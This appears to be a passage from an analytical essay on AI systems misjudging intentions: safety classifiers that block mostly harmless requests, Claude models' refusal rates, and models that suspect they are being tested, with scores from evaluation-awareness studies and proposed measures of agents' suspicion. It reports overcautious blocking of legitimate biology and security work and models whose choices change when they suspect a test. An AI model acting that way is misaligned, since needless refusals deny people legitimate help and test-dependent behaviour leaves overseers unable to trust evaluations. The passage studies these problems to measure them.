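Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and that the classifiers block 5 per cent of all requests. At least 49 of every 50 blocked requests are then harmless, even if the classifiers catch every malicious one. A person who was wrong about others that often would seem paranoid. But the blocks are worthwhile if one successful attack would do more harm than needlessly answering 49 harmless requests with an older model, and an attack with a biological weapon clearly would. thezvi accepts the needless blocks because the realistic alternative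 was to have no access to the new model.

A simpler explanation for most of these blocks is that the classifiers respond to the subject of a request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, whoever is asking. That would explain why Vals AI found near-total refusals, since a system that weighed each user's purpose should have let at least some of the questions through.

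Changes to the rules also affect how often classifiers are triggered, without any change in how well a system understands its users. The classifiers for Claude Opus 5 were triggered 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes this partly to a new rule that let users have source code analysed. Anthropic reported that the model itself had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model.

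Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report on the models' tests published with them, acknowledges that the company's classifiers still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". That policy is deliberate and doesn't require a false belief about anyone. The report also describes the opposite error, in that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept users' claims of authorisation that it had no way to check.

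A lower refusal rate can mean either that a system has become better at distinguishing malicious users from legitimate ones or that it has become less suspicious of everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. It therefore seems to have become less suspicious of everyone.

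Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to screen requests more accurately than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports about 55 per cent fewer blocks overall, with 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers are blocking fewer harmless requests without missing more real threats.

### Models that suspect a test

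Models sometimes say they think someone is testing them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this older model could often tell a test from real use even when it didn't say so.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion matters. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews a transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored this high:

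| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures aren't evidence of overmentalising, because the transcripts came from tests, so a model that suspected it was being tested was right. To find overmentalising, Anthropic would have to count how often its models suspect a test when real users are asking for ordinary help.

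Even a low rate of false suspicion could matter, because ordinary conversations vastly outnumber tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and suspicion affected a model's choices in 43 per cent of tests and 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 96 per cent of the affected conversations would be ordinary ones. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how a model could be suspicious in many tests and still be wrong most of the time when it is suspicious.

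The harm would depend on what the model does with its suspicion. It might move money carelessly if it takes a real bank account for a dummy, or give a glib answer if it takes a frightened user for an actor. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to say that it suspects a test, but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This protects users without correcting the model's belief, much as a dislike of unfair offers would have protected the simulated receiver.

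cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. A model that double-checks its work because it suspects a test is very different from one that stops taking the task seriously. For Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour.

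A model may not need much theory of mind to suspect a test either. It could use DoM(1), in the formal sense, by thinking about someone who is watching to see what it does. But it could also learn to associate the word "test" with the tidy plots and suspiciously convenient evidence that test scenarios often have, much as people recognise an exam question about two trains leaving a station without thinking about the examiner.

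Scoring also involves attributing mental states to the model. The judge has to decide whether internal signs of test awareness led to a choice or were merely present when the model made it. A judge who looks too hard for hidden motives could wrongly conclude that test awareness led to the choice.

### What evaluators could measure

Wagner and colleagues recommend tests with changing situations, like those in psychologists' experiments, rather than more questions about stories. In such a test, evaluators could set the depth of reasoning and honesty of an agent's partners, and would then know when the agent's suspicion was justified.

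Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of success. Suppose an agent meets 100 partners, 10 of whom are deceivers. The table compares an agent that trusts everyone with a more suspicious one.

| | Trusting agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceivers caught, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Honest partners accused, out of 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both agents are right 90 per cent of the time. The suspicious agent prevents nine deceptions but makes nine false accusations, so it is the better choice only if a missed deception does more harm than a false accusation. Evaluators who counted only missed deceptions would always prefer it, so they should report the rates of both errors. If an update lowers one rate and raises the other, the agent may only have become more or less suspicious, but if it lowers both, the agent has become better at judging its partners.

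Evaluators could also measure what misjudging each partner costs:

$$\text{loss}(p)=V^{*}(p)-V(p)$$

Here $V(p)$ is what the agent earned with partner $p$, and $V^{*}(p)$ is what an agent with the right depth would have earned. In the worked ultimatum game example, the DoM(2) receiver's loss with the threshold sender was 2.4. Evaluators should report the loss separately for each partner, because an average depends on the mix of partners they happened to include, and a paranoid agent would score well if most of them were deceivers.

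Some of the partners should be honest and reason deeply. An agent that did badly with simple partners but well with these would be misjudging how deeply its partners reason. If it did badly with both, it might expect the worst of everyone. Evaluators should also record the partner's losses, since a false suspicion can hurt the partner as much as the agent, or even benefit the partner, as it did in the ultimatum game.

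An agent's earnings don't show what it believed. Gurney proposes judging agents mainly by the accuracy of their beliefs, because behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they believe. For example, a person may understand exactly what an AI system can do and still overrule it at the wrong moment. Evaluators could ask an agent in every round how likely its partner is to be deceiving it, and count how many rounds it takes to drop a false suspicion. They would have to check these answers against the agent's choices, because a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

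They would also need to compare the agent's estimate with its partner's real depth. Gurney's measure compares that estimate only with the agent's sophistication, so an agent that wrongly judged a simple partner to be as sophisticated as itself would seem perfectly calibrated.

To test refusals, evaluators could write pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user's purpose. For example, one might ask how a virus spreads, and the other might add that the question is for a school project. A filter based only on subject would treat both the same way. If a system refused the plain question but answered the one about the project, it might be assuming a bad purpose unless the user offered a good one. It might instead have learned to answer requests that contain the word "school", so evaluators would need to vary the wording.

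Results from games may not carry over to real work. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma would also be greedy in a complex negotiation, and recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests and small trials before full use. However, people usually supervise agents more closely during a trial, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems until supervision is relaxed. A supervisor who quietly corrects an agent's false accusations would make it look better calibrated than it is.
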